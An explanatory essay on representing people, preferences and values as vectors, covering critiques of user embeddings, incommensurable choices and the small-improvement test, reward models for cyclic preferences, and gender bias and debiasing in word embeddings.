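| Accuracy | How good are the predictions? | The company |
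| Self-determination | Does the score respect the person's right to decide how they appear in public? | The person |
| Right reasons | Does it reflect the goals, attitudes and motives the person means to show? | The person |
| Moral importance | How much is at stake? | The person |

Engineers who treat a user vector purely as a tool for prediction need only the accuracy row. Greene and Shmueli warn that accuracy is easy to raise by narrowing the set of things to choose from, as with the 12 jokes. They give no formula for combining the criteria, which can conflict. For instance, a surprising recommendation may help someone's identity develop but make the predictions less accurate. One solution they suggest is to let users set the weights.

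Greene and Shmueli grant that feature vectors can be useful, so they can also accept the reply that a tool need not fully represent a person. Their criticism is about what a company is entitled to call personal, and it is stronger when the stakes are higher. A film suggestion that ignores Ruth's reasons may still be a decent one, but if a court sets bail using a score that ignores the defendant's reasons, the score's accuracy is a much weaker defence.

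### From "unfinished" to "impossible to automate"

Birhane (2021), in *The Impossibility of Automating Ambiguity*, argues that systems which sort and forecast people impose order on something fluid and messy. Her doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), contains a version of the article. The central argument has roughly these steps:

1. People are complex adaptive systems. They keep changing through their dealings with other people and their surroundings, and are never finished.
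2. To automate a process, someone must understand it completely, so that a machine can run it reliably from a set beginning to a set end.
3. Nobody can completely understand something that is never finished.
4. So nobody can automate human behaviour, and attempts to classify and predict it by machine are "futile".

Birhane also draws on the complexity theorist Paul Cilliers, who held that a complex system cannot be compressed without losing some of its complexity. A perfect model of a person would therefore have to be as complex as the person. She infers that people are unpredictable in principle, so more data and faster computers would not make them predictable.

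The second step is the weak point, because Cilliers's principle rules out only a perfect model, and useful predictions rarely need one. A spam filter works tolerably well although nobody has a complete theory of fraud. Birhane quotes a remark that living bodies have "more in common with hurricanes than with statues", but forecasters can often say a day or two ahead which stretch of coast a hurricane endangers, even though they can't say which roof tiles it will lift. Probabilities can also be well calibrated when nothing fixes a person's choice in advance. A reward model that gives Ruth a 73 per cent chance of preferring response A is well calibrated if people choose A in about 73 per cent of such cases.

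Birhane concedes much of this. She doesn't oppose all prediction, and she thinks a model may capture a person's "general dynamics" in a particular context and period, but she rules out precise prediction of specific acts. She also accepts that "a portrait of a person, a store mannequin, and a pig" can each be the best model of a human being, depending on whether the purpose is to remember a friend, buy clothes or study biology. After these concessions, her argument shows that prediction will be imperfect, but not that it is futile.

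Birhane writes that a machine able to grasp open-endedness would not be a machine as we know it, which makes her conclusion true by definition. She also cites the poor results of models built to forecast children's lives, but such failures can't show that prediction is impossible in principle.

Birhane's argument about boundaries is stronger. Nothing about a person determines which facts about them matter, so whoever builds the model must decide, and can never be sure that the facts left out were irrelevant. She objects to who chooses the omissions and for what purpose, so pointing out that every description omits things does not answer her.

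Birhane also points out that forecasts can change what they forecast, which Perdomo and colleagues call performative prediction. Suppose Ruth likes war films and comedies equally, but four times in five she plays whatever is at the top of the screen. If the service predicts a war film and puts one there, it will be right at least 80 per cent of the time, and the same would be true if it chose a comedy. High accuracy on later behaviour therefore doesn't show whether the vector described her taste or helped to produce her choices. This objection applies even to engineers who only want a vector to make predictions. They can partly avoid this problem by showing some suggestions at random and recording what people choose, though users will then get some worse suggestions.

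### Identity as a continuing process

Lu, Kay and McKee (2022), in *Subverting machines, fluctuating identities*, also think that identity is never finished, but they hope to build machines that can represent it. They describe identity as autopoietic, a word that the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in 1972 for systems such as living cells, which continually rebuild their own parts. People form an identity, use it among others, and revise it in response to how they react. In most machine learning, engineers choose identity categories that suit the task, and the people in those categories have no way to revise them.

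The paper criticises the assumption that identity is discrete, static and essential. A well-known dataset on criminal defendants, for example, has six racial categories, one of which is "Other". Continuous numbers would help represent the paper's fictional Alice, who is "mostly straight" but whom most systems would record as heterosexual, but not her colleague Bob, who calls himself heterosexual in a survey at work and looks only for men on a dating app. A vector that varied with the setting could record both. Lu, Kay and McKee would still object if the system treated each record as the objective truth about Bob in that setting and didn't allow the categories to change.

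This criticism fits datasets with fixed labels better than it fits embeddings. Nobody has to define a category for Ruth's embedding, and engineers can retrain the whole space as people's behaviour changes, so the vectors needn't be static. But although Ruth's vector changes when she plays a film or hides a Pin, she still can't tell the service that it has grouped her with the wrong people, or that the grouping makes no sense to her.

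Lu, Kay and McKee sketch two remedies. In one, a program proposes an identity label for a person in each situation and learns from how satisfied the person is with it. In the other, members of a community describe themselves and one another in their own words, and a language model learns from the descriptions. They admit that it is unclear how to measure satisfaction, and that the language model would reflect only the people who took part. They also question whether people would benefit if today's companies understood identity better. The paper supports giving people some control over how systems categorise them, but it doesn't show that vectors are unsuitable for representing people, since both designs would still compute with vectors.

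### The pull of common usage

Letting people use their own words has a drawback. If a trade unionist writes that she values solidarity, a language model interprets the word using what it learned from other people's texts. Berry, in *What is Vector Space?*, an essay from March 2026, argues that vector spaces pull contested concepts towards their dominant usage, which he calls "vector conformism". His example is "solidarity" and "compliance", which name opposite relations to authority but appear in similar contexts, such as workplaces and institutions. If the space is too coarse to distinguish them, Berry thinks, "solidarity" will probably shift towards "compliance", because institutions write so much about compliance.

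He uses "coarse" partly to mean that the numbers in the vectors have few digits. The usual format stores each number in 16 bits, only seven of which store the digits after the first. In *The Vector Medium* (2026), he adds that "Hegelian freedom" and "Marxian freedom" would have neighbouring vectors, although the two ideas are closer to being opposed. Some of his claims are interpretations, but most could be tested by experiment.

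| Claim | Kind | Evidence Berry offers |
|---|---|---|
| The usual number format keeps two to three decimal digits | Empirical | The layout of the format |
| Lower precision harms fine distinctions first | Empirical | "Suggestive evidence", with no study named |
| "Solidarity" slides towards "compliance" | Empirical | An example, with no measurement |
| "Hegelian freedom" and "Marxian freedom" have nearby vectors | Empirical | None |
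| Models trained on their own output can become narrower and eventually break down | Empirical | Work by Shumailov and colleagues, from 2024 |
| The dense regions of the space work as ideology | Interpretation | An argument from critical theory |

The number format alone is unlikely to produce the slide. Rounding a number to the 16-bit format changes it by at most about 0.4 per cent, which turns a whole vector by less than a quarter of a degree. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are 26 degrees apart, so rounding them once can't merge them. Errors may build up over a model's many layers, and Berry also discusses four-bit formats, which allow only 16 values. But rounding moves a number to the nearest available value, which doesn't favour a word's common meaning.

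Berry himself names the training text and the training objective as the main causes, and these could act through a simpler mechanism, averaging. Suppose that 90 per cent of a word's uses have a meaning at (1, 0) and 10 per cent have one at (0, 1). A model that gives the word a single vector averaging its uses will place it at (0.9, 0.1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the common meaning and only 0.11 with the rare one. Word2vec can have this problem, but a language model could use the context of a paragraph about a strike to keep the unionist's meaning distinct. A single word in a profile box gives the model much less context.

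A researcher could test the claim about precision by measuring the angles between contested words in the same model at 16-bit and 4-bit precision, with uncontested words for comparison. Berry worries that interpretability research might rediscover the dominant meanings as neat features and so confirm the conformism instead of detecting it. That worry is reasonable for features that researchers find by searching a model, but it applies less to a comparison of words they chose in advance.

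Berry warns in *Vector Theory* (2026) that nearby vectors don't show that an association is true, because words that often occur together get nearby vectors either way. The vector for "techno" in Kozlowski and colleagues' existing data is an example.

### Profiles that are not portraits

Goriunova (2019), in *The Digital Subject*, describes how one of her doctoral students went to a talk by MaxPoint, an advertising company that combined census, banking, browsing and location data. The speaker said that one dot on a map was probably a woman on a particular street in South London who ordered organic vegetables and many books, used the London Overground and was not on Twitter. As the speaker added details, the student realised that the woman was Goriunova.

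Goriunova calls what companies construct from people's data a digital subject. She defines it as neither a human being nor a representation of one but "a distance between the two". The distance consists of everything companies do to the data, such as matching records, sorting people into groups and filling gaps with information about others. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences, for instance, starts from an advertiser's customers and looks for users with similar attributes. A looser match finds more people, but they are less similar to those customers. A profile can even describe a likely person about whom the company has no data.

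Goriunova therefore agrees that a profile can be useful without describing the whole person. Someone who looks at sofas online will see advertisements for sofas, and the advertiser has no interest in whether that person also reads a great deal. It also matters little whether the data reflect the person's real life. In 2014 the artist Amalia Ulman spent five months posting staged photographs of an invented life on Instagram. Goriunova argues that such data can still train models and generate profiles, although Ulman would have no use for some of the products that companies advertised because of her posts.

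The MaxPoint story counts against the strongest version of this view. The student recognised Goriunova because the details were true of her, so the profile represented her well enough to identify her. The story is still consistent with a more modest claim, that a profile may be loosely or tightly connected to a person and that somebody has to establish the connection. In an interview about her book *Ideal Subjects* (2025), Goriunova told Nevala that the distance between profile and person also lets people dispute that a profile is them.

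In the same interview, Goriunova discusses a Spotify feature from 2023 that matched listeners to characters such as the Hypnotist. Spotify invented the characters and based the match on many other people's listening, but presented the result as a fact about the listener. A company that does this can't defend itself by saying its vectors are only tools. She thinks people may start wanting to resemble the profiles, just as they want to be in the top percentile of an intelligence test.

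### What can be embedded

The book *Vector Media* (Impett and Offert, 2026) is more about pictures, texts and sounds than about people. Some models represent all three as vectors in the same space, so a program can compare a photograph of a cathedral with a sentence about one. In economics, a thing's exchange value is what it will fetch in trade, as opposed to what it is good for. Impett and Offert use the term "neural exchange value" for the value that cultural objects acquire when they are placed in such a space. According to the publisher's description, what then matters is not what a thing is "but that it can be embedded".

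A program that compares vectors can use only what has a vector, just as a library catalogue contains only what somebody wrote on the cards. The reply that every description omits things is fair up to a point. But a reader may still come across a book on the shelf that has no card, whereas people using a service that shows only what a vector search returns will never come across a film there that has no vector.

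The bolder reading is that institutions and their customers come to value things, and perhaps people, by how well they embed. This is a claim about behaviour outside the models, so it would need evidence that people such as musicians or job applicants had changed what they do to suit a vector search. Impett and Offert recommend studying embedding spaces as well as datasets, which would show how a model compares things but not whether people have adopted its comparisons.

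Berry cites Impett and Offert's observation that the spaces of different models are incompatible, and that the same concept can have different coordinates in each. Neural exchange value is therefore more like a gift voucher than like money, since a vector from one model can't be used in another unless someone works out a conversion. Within a single space, a program can compute a similarity between any two things that have vectors, including two people's values, whether or not those values have a common measure.

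## The view that values cannot be put on common axes

Some philosophers deny that the similarity of two vectors measures anything when the vectors stand for values. Isaiah Berlin argued that liberty, equality, mercy and loyalty can't be ranked on a single scale because they have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies this argument to machines. Under its interpretation of Berlin, there are no correct weights for engineers to give such values.

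Critics of common axes often conflate three claims: that people cannot rank some options, that some preferences are circular, and that a record of people's preferences is not a record of their values. These claims need separate tests, because a model that can represent circular preferences may still fail on options that nobody can rank.

### Sartre's student and the small improvement

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. The student knew roughly how much he could contribute to the war and how miserable his mother would be without him, and still found neither option better. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, a paper from the 2026 FAccT conference, Wang (2025) uses this case to ask whether a machine could recognise such a choice.

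Two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Incommensurability is a relation between options, not between kinds of value. Apples and oranges differ in kind, but a shopper may be exactly indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges.

Philosophers use the small-improvement test to tell incommensurable options from equal ones. In the student's case, A is joining, B is staying, and A+ is joining with a slightly larger contribution to the fight. The student prefers A+ to A. If A and B were equally good, he would have to prefer A+ to B as well, just as someone indifferent between two identical banknotes must prefer either one plus a penny to the other. But he has no preference between A+ and B, so A and B were not equal.

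A model that gives each option a single reward must fail this test on the usual reading, in which a higher reward means a preference and equal rewards mean a tie. To show no preference between A and B, the model must give both the same reward, say 5. It must give A+ a higher reward than A, say 5.1, which is also higher than B's. A Bradley-Terry model then predicts that the student picks A+ over B 52.5 per cent of the time. Low-rank reward models fail in the same way, because they also give each option a single reward for each person.

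An engineer might add a margin, so that rewards less than 1 apart count as no preference. With A at 4.2, B at 5 and A+ at 5.8, the model then ranks A+ above A and ranks neither above or below B. But a second improvement of the same size raises A to 7.4, and the model ranks that above B. No choice of numbers avoids this, because two options that are both less than 1 from B are less than 2 apart, and two noticeable improvements add up to at least 2. The margin also counts small savings that nobody would refuse, such as a euro off the same train ticket, as no preference.

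### Weighted sums, Pareto fronts and sets of weights

One of the two usual ways for a program to combine several objectives is a weighted sum, like Pinterest's score for a Pin. This gives each option a single number and therefore fails the test. Planning software for self-driving cars also uses a weighted sum, with weights for safety, comfort and progress that engineers set by running test scenarios. Wang notes that nobody claims these weights are a defensible judgement about how to share out risk.

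The alternative is a Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats on one objective without losing on another. If joining scores 10 for the war and 2 for the mother, and staying scores 2 and 10, both are on the front. Raising joining's scores to 11 and 2 makes it better than before but still not better than staying, which is the result the test requires. *The Specification Trap* calls this method a real improvement over a single number.

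Wang objects that a Pareto front does not distinguish hard choices from easy ones. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are both on the front, because the cake is better on the objective of eating cake. Two bundles of fruit can also both be on it, whether a shopper is indifferent between them or finds them incommensurable. A front is still useful for removing bad options. In a study Wang describes, Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers, plotted the ones where saving more lives would mean less equal access, and left the choice to policymakers. But the plot does not show which of the remaining pairs are hard to choose between.

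Wang's proposed solution builds on the view of the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. The program keeps several sets of weights, each a permissible way to trade off the objectives, and ranks one option above another only if all the sets agree. Wang's example is a choice between a holiday in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture, and one in Lisbon, which is cheaper.

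| | Architecture | Savings | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Total with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 8 | 5 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Lisbon | 5 | 8 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Lisbon, slightly cheaper | 5 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.4 |

The two sets of weights rank Barcelona and Lisbon differently. Both rank the cheaper version of Lisbon above the original, but they still differ on whether it ranks above Barcelona, so the model passes the test. If Lisbon's savings rise to 10, both rank it above Barcelona, so the choice is no longer hard. Both would also rank preventing the Holocaust above the cake.

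This replaces a person's single weight vector with a collection of vectors. A choice is hard when the difference between the two options has a positive dot product with some of these vectors and a negative one with others. The options keep their coordinates on common axes, so the test counts against a fixed exchange rate between values but not against common axes. Wang has not built the system, and somebody would still have to decide which weights are permissible. The system's boundaries are also suspiciously sharp, since Lisbon stops being a hard choice at savings just above 9.5.

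### The view that hard choices are only uncertain

A minority of philosophers hold that either one of the student's options is better or they are exactly equal, and that he doesn't know which. This view, called epistemicism, can explain his answers with one reward number per option. Suppose he thinks the difference in worth between joining and staying follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 5, and that the small improvement is worth 0.2. He is then certain that A+ is better than A, but only 51.6 per cent confident that A+ is better than B.

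Wang replies that the choice would stay hard even if the student could predict exactly what he would contribute and how his mother would fare. An epistemicist can answer that the student would still be unsure how much each outcome is worth. The two sides disagree more clearly about what he should do next. If he is merely uncertain, A+ has a slightly higher expected worth than B, so he ought to lean towards it and is mistaken if he doesn't, whereas if the options are incommensurable, he has made no mistake. Wang says most philosophers in the field accept incommensurability, and doesn't try to refute the epistemicist view.

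The disagreement also affects how an engineer should interpret a set of weights like the one in the holiday example. Under epistemicism, the weights are rival guesses about one correct set, which enough data about the person should identify. If Wang is right, some spread in the weights would remain no matter how much the person told the program.

Ordinary preference data can hardly settle whether values can be put on common axes, because people have to pick one of two responses. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people usually can't answer "these can't be compared", and concludes that current alignment is "flawed from the start". Wang doubts that adding this option would help, since few respondents could reliably tell incommensurable options from equal or unfamiliar ones. Still, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*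 (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites two experimental studies, by Cettolin and Riedl and by Nielsen and Rigotti, as evidence that people's preferences are incomplete. Careful experiments may therefore detect such gaps even if a quick survey can't.

Chatbots readily describe a choice as hard. Wang argues that the model is only predicting what people write about such choices, and isn't weighing the wine in Lisbon against the buildings in Barcelona for itself. This criticism may be too hasty for a chatbot used for advice, because a correct prediction that most people would find the choice hard is useful.

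### Preferences that run in a circle

Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has cyclic preferences, which a Bradley-Terry model cannot represent. The student's problem is different because he lacks a preference, whereas someone with cyclic preferences has one for every pair of options.

In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fix this with general preference embeddings. Each response gets a vector, as before, but the program compares two responses with a formula that changes sign when their order is swapped. In two dimensions, with vectors of length 1, the score of one response over another is the sine of the difference between their angles. A positive score means people prefer the first response, and the usual logistic formula turns the score into a probability.

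With A at 0 degrees, B at 240 and C at 120, the scores are:

- A over B: sin(0° − 240°) = 0.87
- B over C: sin(240° − 120°) = 0.87
- C over A: sin(120° − 0°) = 0.87

The sine of −120 degrees is minus the sine of 120 degrees, so if A scores 0.87 against B, B scores −0.87 against A. Each response therefore beats the next with a probability of about 70 per cent, and a scaling factor can make the preferences stronger. Cosine similarity could not represent these preferences because it gives A against B the same score as B against A.

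For longer vectors, the program splits the coordinates into pairs, each forming a plane, and adds up the scores from all the planes. If one response has coordinates (a₁, a₂) in a plane and another has (b₁, b₂), the first response's score over the second there is a₂b₁ − a₁b₂. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors of 2k numbers can exactly reproduce any table of scores between k responses, including every possible cycle, provided that swapping two responses reverses the sign of their score. The theorem guarantees that suitable vectors exist, but not that training will find them or that they will predict preferences between new responses.

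Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four sets of cyclic comparisons they built from a public collection of rated responses, with cycles among qualities such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. The embeddings predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley-Terry reward models predicted between 50 and 63 per cent correctly. This shows that the method can learn cycles, but not that cycles are common in people's preferences.

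On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the embeddings raised the average score from 74.9 to 82.3 per cent with a small language model, but only from 90.6 to 91.9 with a larger one. When Zhang and colleagues used the embeddings to train a chatbot, it beat a reference model more often than a chatbot trained with ordinary rewards did. Its responses were also longer, and after three rounds of training, the chatbot trained with ordinary rewards did better when the comparison was corrected for length.

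Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, got a better result by keeping the planes separate during training. They used three planes, rescaled the scores in each so that none could dominate, and shifted weight away from any plane that the chatbot started to exploit. Their chatbot won 56.5 per cent of length-corrected comparisons, against 41.9 per cent for a similarly trained one with a single reward, and its responses were shorter. The improvement may have little to do with cycles, since rescaling separate scores could also help when every preference is consistent.

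### Cycles that nobody holds

Pooled preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose Ruth ranks three responses A, B, C; Omar ranks them B, C, A; and Lena ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, analyse a cycle of three responses in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. For a Bradley-Terry model to predict this, each response's reward must exceed that of the response it beats by log 2, or about 0.69. The three differences would then add up to 2.08, but differences between fixed numbers around a cycle always add up to zero. The best the model can do is to give all three responses the same reward and predict 50 per cent for every pair.

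If the model's features are too coarse to distinguish A from C, the model treats them as one kind of response. That response beats B two thirds of the time when it is A and one third of the time when it is C, which averages to a half. Merging A and C removes the cycle, so a single reward fits the remaining data perfectly, but only because the features have discarded the information about who preferred what.

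Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's avoidable error is always the sum of two parts. Embedding loss comes from features that treat different responses as the same, and agreement cost comes from comparisons that no single reward can fit. They derive a minimum for each part. As the features become richer, the minimum embedding loss never rises and the minimum agreement cost never falls. In experiments with ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot conversations, total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of dimensions.

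Despite this trade-off, richer features need never increase the total error of the best possible reward, because a reward built on them can leave out the extra detail and match the coarser reward. In the example with Ruth, Omar and Lena, both sets of features lead to the same prediction of 50 per cent. If an intermediate number of dimensions works best, the cause must therefore be imperfect fitting, limits on the rewards, or small sets of features that aren't simplified versions of the large ones.

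Giving Ruth, Omar and Lena separate rewards would remove the cycle, because each person's preferences are consistent. A general preference embedding instead represents the cycle, but it doesn't determine which response to give. Zhang and colleagues propose a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average, which here means giving each response a third of the time. Separate rewards would not help with people whose own preferences are cyclic, and Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that some people have such preferences.

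### The student's choice as an embedding

The small-improvement test also applies to general preference embeddings. The scores should be 0 for A against B, 0 for A+ against B, and positive for A+ against A. Unit vectors in a single plane cannot produce these scores. Their score is the sine of the angle between them, so a score of 0 means they point in the same or opposite directions. A and A+ would then both lie on the same line as B, and their score against each other would also be 0.

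Two planes are enough to represent these preferences, one for the war and one for the mother. The two versions of joining, A and A+, can sit at (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), with B at (0, 0, 1, 0). In the first plane, A+ scores 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1 over A. Both A and A+ score 0 against B, because B has only zeros in the first plane and they have only zeros in the second.

A score of 0 means only that the model predicts a probability of 50 per cent, as it does when comparing a response with itself. The score does not show whether the options are tied, the model lacks data about them, or they are incommensurable. Wang makes the same point about entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities.

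A researcher could rule out an exact tie between options A and B by offering improved versions of A. Ruling out uncertainty would be much harder. If a student who was merely uncertain chose an improved version, A+, over B 51.6 per cent of the time, it would take about 4,000 of his answers to put that share two standard errors above a half, and he would probably make up his mind before giving that many.

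### Preferences as evidence of values

Even complete and consistent preferences may be poor evidence of a person's values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the usual approach to alignment "preferentist", because it treats preferences as an adequate representation of values and aims to satisfy them. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and from concepts such as honesty, beauty and health, and a preference shows only that a person favoured one option over another.

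The same choices can fit very different accounts of what a person values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine somebody who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One utility function assigns a higher value to apples than to oranges. Another assigns 1 to exactly this sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else. Both fit the data perfectly, but the second is useless for predicting what the person will buy next week.

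More realistic explanations can be just as hard to tell apart. Suppose that two managers always choose the draft reference that mentions an employee's mistakes, one because she values honesty and the other because he is afraid of being sued. Their choices would give them the same vector. If their lawyer told them that nobody could sue over a reference, only he would start choosing the flattering draft. Comparisons that varied the legal risk would expose the difference, but only if somebody thought to include them.

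Wang adds that a choice may not reflect a preference. Someone who books Lisbon may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking it over. In the last case there was no earlier preference for a vector to represent. If Sartre's student decided to fight after long reflection, Wang would say he had remade himself.

Giving each value its own coordinate, such as one for honesty and another for helpfulness, only partly answers Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' criticism. They point out that judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what the other person is trying to do, and that judging whether a research paper is novel requires comparing it with what others have published. The same paper could be novel in March and not in June, so no fixed function of its text gives the right coordinate for novelty. They suggest modelling decisions in three steps: people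 evaluate the options by each concept separately, weigh the results against one another where they can, and then decide, sometimes without a complete ranking. A vector of separate ratings can represent the first step, so the criticism applies mainly to systems that store only the final preference.

Part of the dispute is about what "values" means. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) defines values as "systematic preferences", while *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises developers for substituting preferences for values. Under the first definition, choices are the right kind of evidence, though a handful of choices may not reveal a systematic preference. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* also holds that most values are implicit and that people rely on them without being aware of it. If so, asking the two managers for their reasons would not always settle the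 matter either.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with norms for their role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of with preferences. The people affected would negotiate these norms. Wang objects that norms can conflict too. An assistant that should be both candid and kind may have to choose between incommensurable answers, so replacing preferences with norms does not solve the original problem. Wang also expects preference data to remain important because they are plentiful, and because the alternatives rely more on experts and are therefore less democratic.

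The first objection is right that norms don't abolish hard choices, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues never claimed they would. They discuss incommensurability separately from bounded rationality (the shortcuts of a mind with limited time and memory), although Wang says they treat the first as a form of the second. They also recommend representations that leave some pairs of options unranked. A role can also determine what to do when no option is better. A good assistant could set out both of the student's options and let him decide, whereas a self-driving car in traffic can't leave the decision to its passenger.

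### A separate space for each agent

*Interpretation as Linear Transformation* (Amornbunchornvej, 2025) makes a more radical proposal, replacing shared axes with a separate value space for each agent, human or artificial, each with its own dimensions. When one agent communicates an idea to another, a matrix converts the idea's vector from the sender's space to the receiver's. A separate matrix converts vectors in the other direction, and the two matrices need not be inverses.

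In one of the paper's examples, person A cares about creativity, social usefulness and money, and represents a project to make non-commercial art as (1, 0.5, 0). The matrix that converts A's ideas for person B multiplies the first number by zero and keeps the other two, so B receives (0, 0.5, 0) and sees a mildly useful project. A purely creative project, (1, 0, 0), becomes (0, 0, 0) and has no value for B. Amornbunchornvej uses the matrix's null space, the set of vectors it turns into zero, to model blindness to another person's values.

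This removes the need for one list of values that fits everyone. It also explains how two people can agree on all the facts, speak honestly and still fail to understand each other. B would need a new dimension or a different matrix, rather than more evidence, to see the point of the art project.

The proposal uses a linear conversion, so doubling an idea doubles what the other person receives, and combining two ideas delivers the sum of what each would deliver alone. Amornbunchornvej defends this assumption as a first approximation, just as a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. But someone who would welcome either a joke or a condolence alone may find the two together dreadful. Amornbunchornvej also assumes that people who share a trade or practice acquire the same dimensions, so two engineers understand each other better than an engineer and a philosopher do.

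Someone must also find the matrix, and Amornbunchornvej suggests fitting it to pairs of statements that human raters or a model have matched across the two people. That requires deciding that A's "freedom" corresponds to B's "freedom" before fitting the matrix, but A and B may be arguing largely about whether it does.

The same difficulty arises within each agent, because the framework values every idea with a single real number. Its examples and main theorems use either the sum of the vector's entries or the vector's length. Length also has the defect of giving an ideal and its exact opposite the same value. Any single number fails the small-improvement test in the case of Sartre's student, even if he has a space that nobody else shares. If joining and staying are both worth 5 to him, he has to leave his mother as soon as joining is worth 5.1.

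## Whether personal attributes such as gender are directions

Gender seems an easier case for a vector space than liberty or loyalty, because researchers can check a gender direction against words whose gender nobody disputes. They found such a direction in word vectors and tried to remove it. Later, they looked for users' gender in chatbots' activations.

### Finding the direction and deleting it

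Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied 300-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on Google News. They took ten word pairs, such as she and he, daughter and son, and Mary and John, and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. The ten differences were not parallel, partly because some words have other uses, as in "man a station" or "grandfather a regulation". But a single direction accounted for most of the variation, far more than one would for ten random vectors, and the researchers took it as the gender direction.

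American crowd workers listed words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words with a gender stereotype, such as "sewing". Sorting the words by whether their vectors were closer to "she" or to "he" matched the workers' judgements for 92 per cent of the words gendered by definition and 89 per cent of the stereotyped words. Among occupations, the most extreme on the "she" side were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and the most extreme on the "he" side were maestro, skipper and protégé.

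Bolukbasi and colleagues worried about how these associations would affect programs that use the vectors. In their hypothetical example, two computer science students have web pages that differ only in the names John and Mary, and a search engine that uses the vectors ranks John's page higher.

Their remedy subtracts from each word's vector the part that lies along the gender direction. Suppose that direction is (1, 0), with "she" on the positive side, and "nurse" is at (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.6, so the part of "nurse" along the gender direction is 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.8), which the program stretches back to length 1, giving (0, 1). "Nurse" is now at right angles to the gender direction. A further step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word, such as "babysit", is equally far from both. In the original vectors,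 "babysit" was much closer to "grandmother".

Removing gender from word vectors requires deciding which words should keep it, such as "queen." Bolukbasi and colleagues chose 218 such words using dictionary definitions, then used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the three million words and phrases in the vocabulary. They admit that the choice is partly subjective and give the example that some women have beards.

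The removal worked by the paper's own measures. Crowd workers judged 19 per cent of 150 automatically generated analogies of the form "she is to x as he is to y" to be stereotyped before the removal, and 6 per cent after it. Scores on standard tests of word similarity hardly changed.

### What the neighbours still reveal

Three years later, *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that most of the gender information was still there. Adding two words to the example shows why. Suppose "receptionist" is at (0.8, 0.6) and "captain" is at (−0.8, −0.6), and that the second coordinate measures how much a job involves looking after people. After the removal, "nurse" and "receptionist" are both at (0, 1) and "captain" is at (0, −1). None of them has a gender component left, but anyone who knows that people think of receptionists as women can guess the stereotype for nurses.

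Real word vectors behave in much the same way. Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender components in the original vectors and used a standard program to sort them into two clusters by position. The clusters matched the words' gender 99.9 per cent of the time with the original vectors and 92.5 per cent after the removal. In another test, a classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original gender of 4,000 others with 98.3 per cent accuracy on the original vectors and 88.9 per cent on the altered ones. The classifier was 96.5 per cent accurate on vectors from a rival method, which tried to confine gender to a single coordinate during training so that engineers could drop that coordinate afterwards.

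Bolukbasi and colleagues had already noticed indirect associations of this kind. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed about two thirds of its similarity to "softball" to gender. Removing the gender component moved "receptionist" down the list of jobs close to "softball", but they had no reliable way to measure such effects across the whole vocabulary.

Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association, but does not determine it. A program that sorts job applications could therefore learn to favour men from words that tend to appear in men's applications, even if none of those words still had a component along the gender direction.

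Reading gender from a direction and removing gender by deleting that direction are therefore different tests of the claim that gender is a direction. One direction in the word vectors is enough to predict people's judgements about gender, but deleting it doesn't remove gender, because much the same information is also available elsewhere in the space.

### Analogies that rule out the unbiased answer

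The analogies that made the bias of word vectors famous are weaker evidence of it than the gender direction itself. The standard program for solving analogies is not allowed to return any of its three input words, so it can never answer "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor". The king and queen calculation depends on the same rule. When Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) removed the rule in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, the program's answer changed from "gynecologist" to "doctor". For "man is to computer programmer as woman is to", the analogy in the title of Bolukbasi and colleagues' paper, the answer changed from "homemaker" to "computer programmer".

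The answer "doctor" is not useful evidence that the vectors are unbiased, because without the rule the program often repeats its second input whatever the question. It also completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "king", and its accuracy on the standard Google test drops from 74 to 21 per cent.

The formula that Bolukbasi and colleagues used to generate their 150 analogies also excludes repeated words, because it scores a pair of identical words as zero. When they completed the analogy "he is to doctor as she is to X", the answer changed from "nurse" to "physician" after they removed the gender direction, but the formula could not have returned "doctor" in either case.

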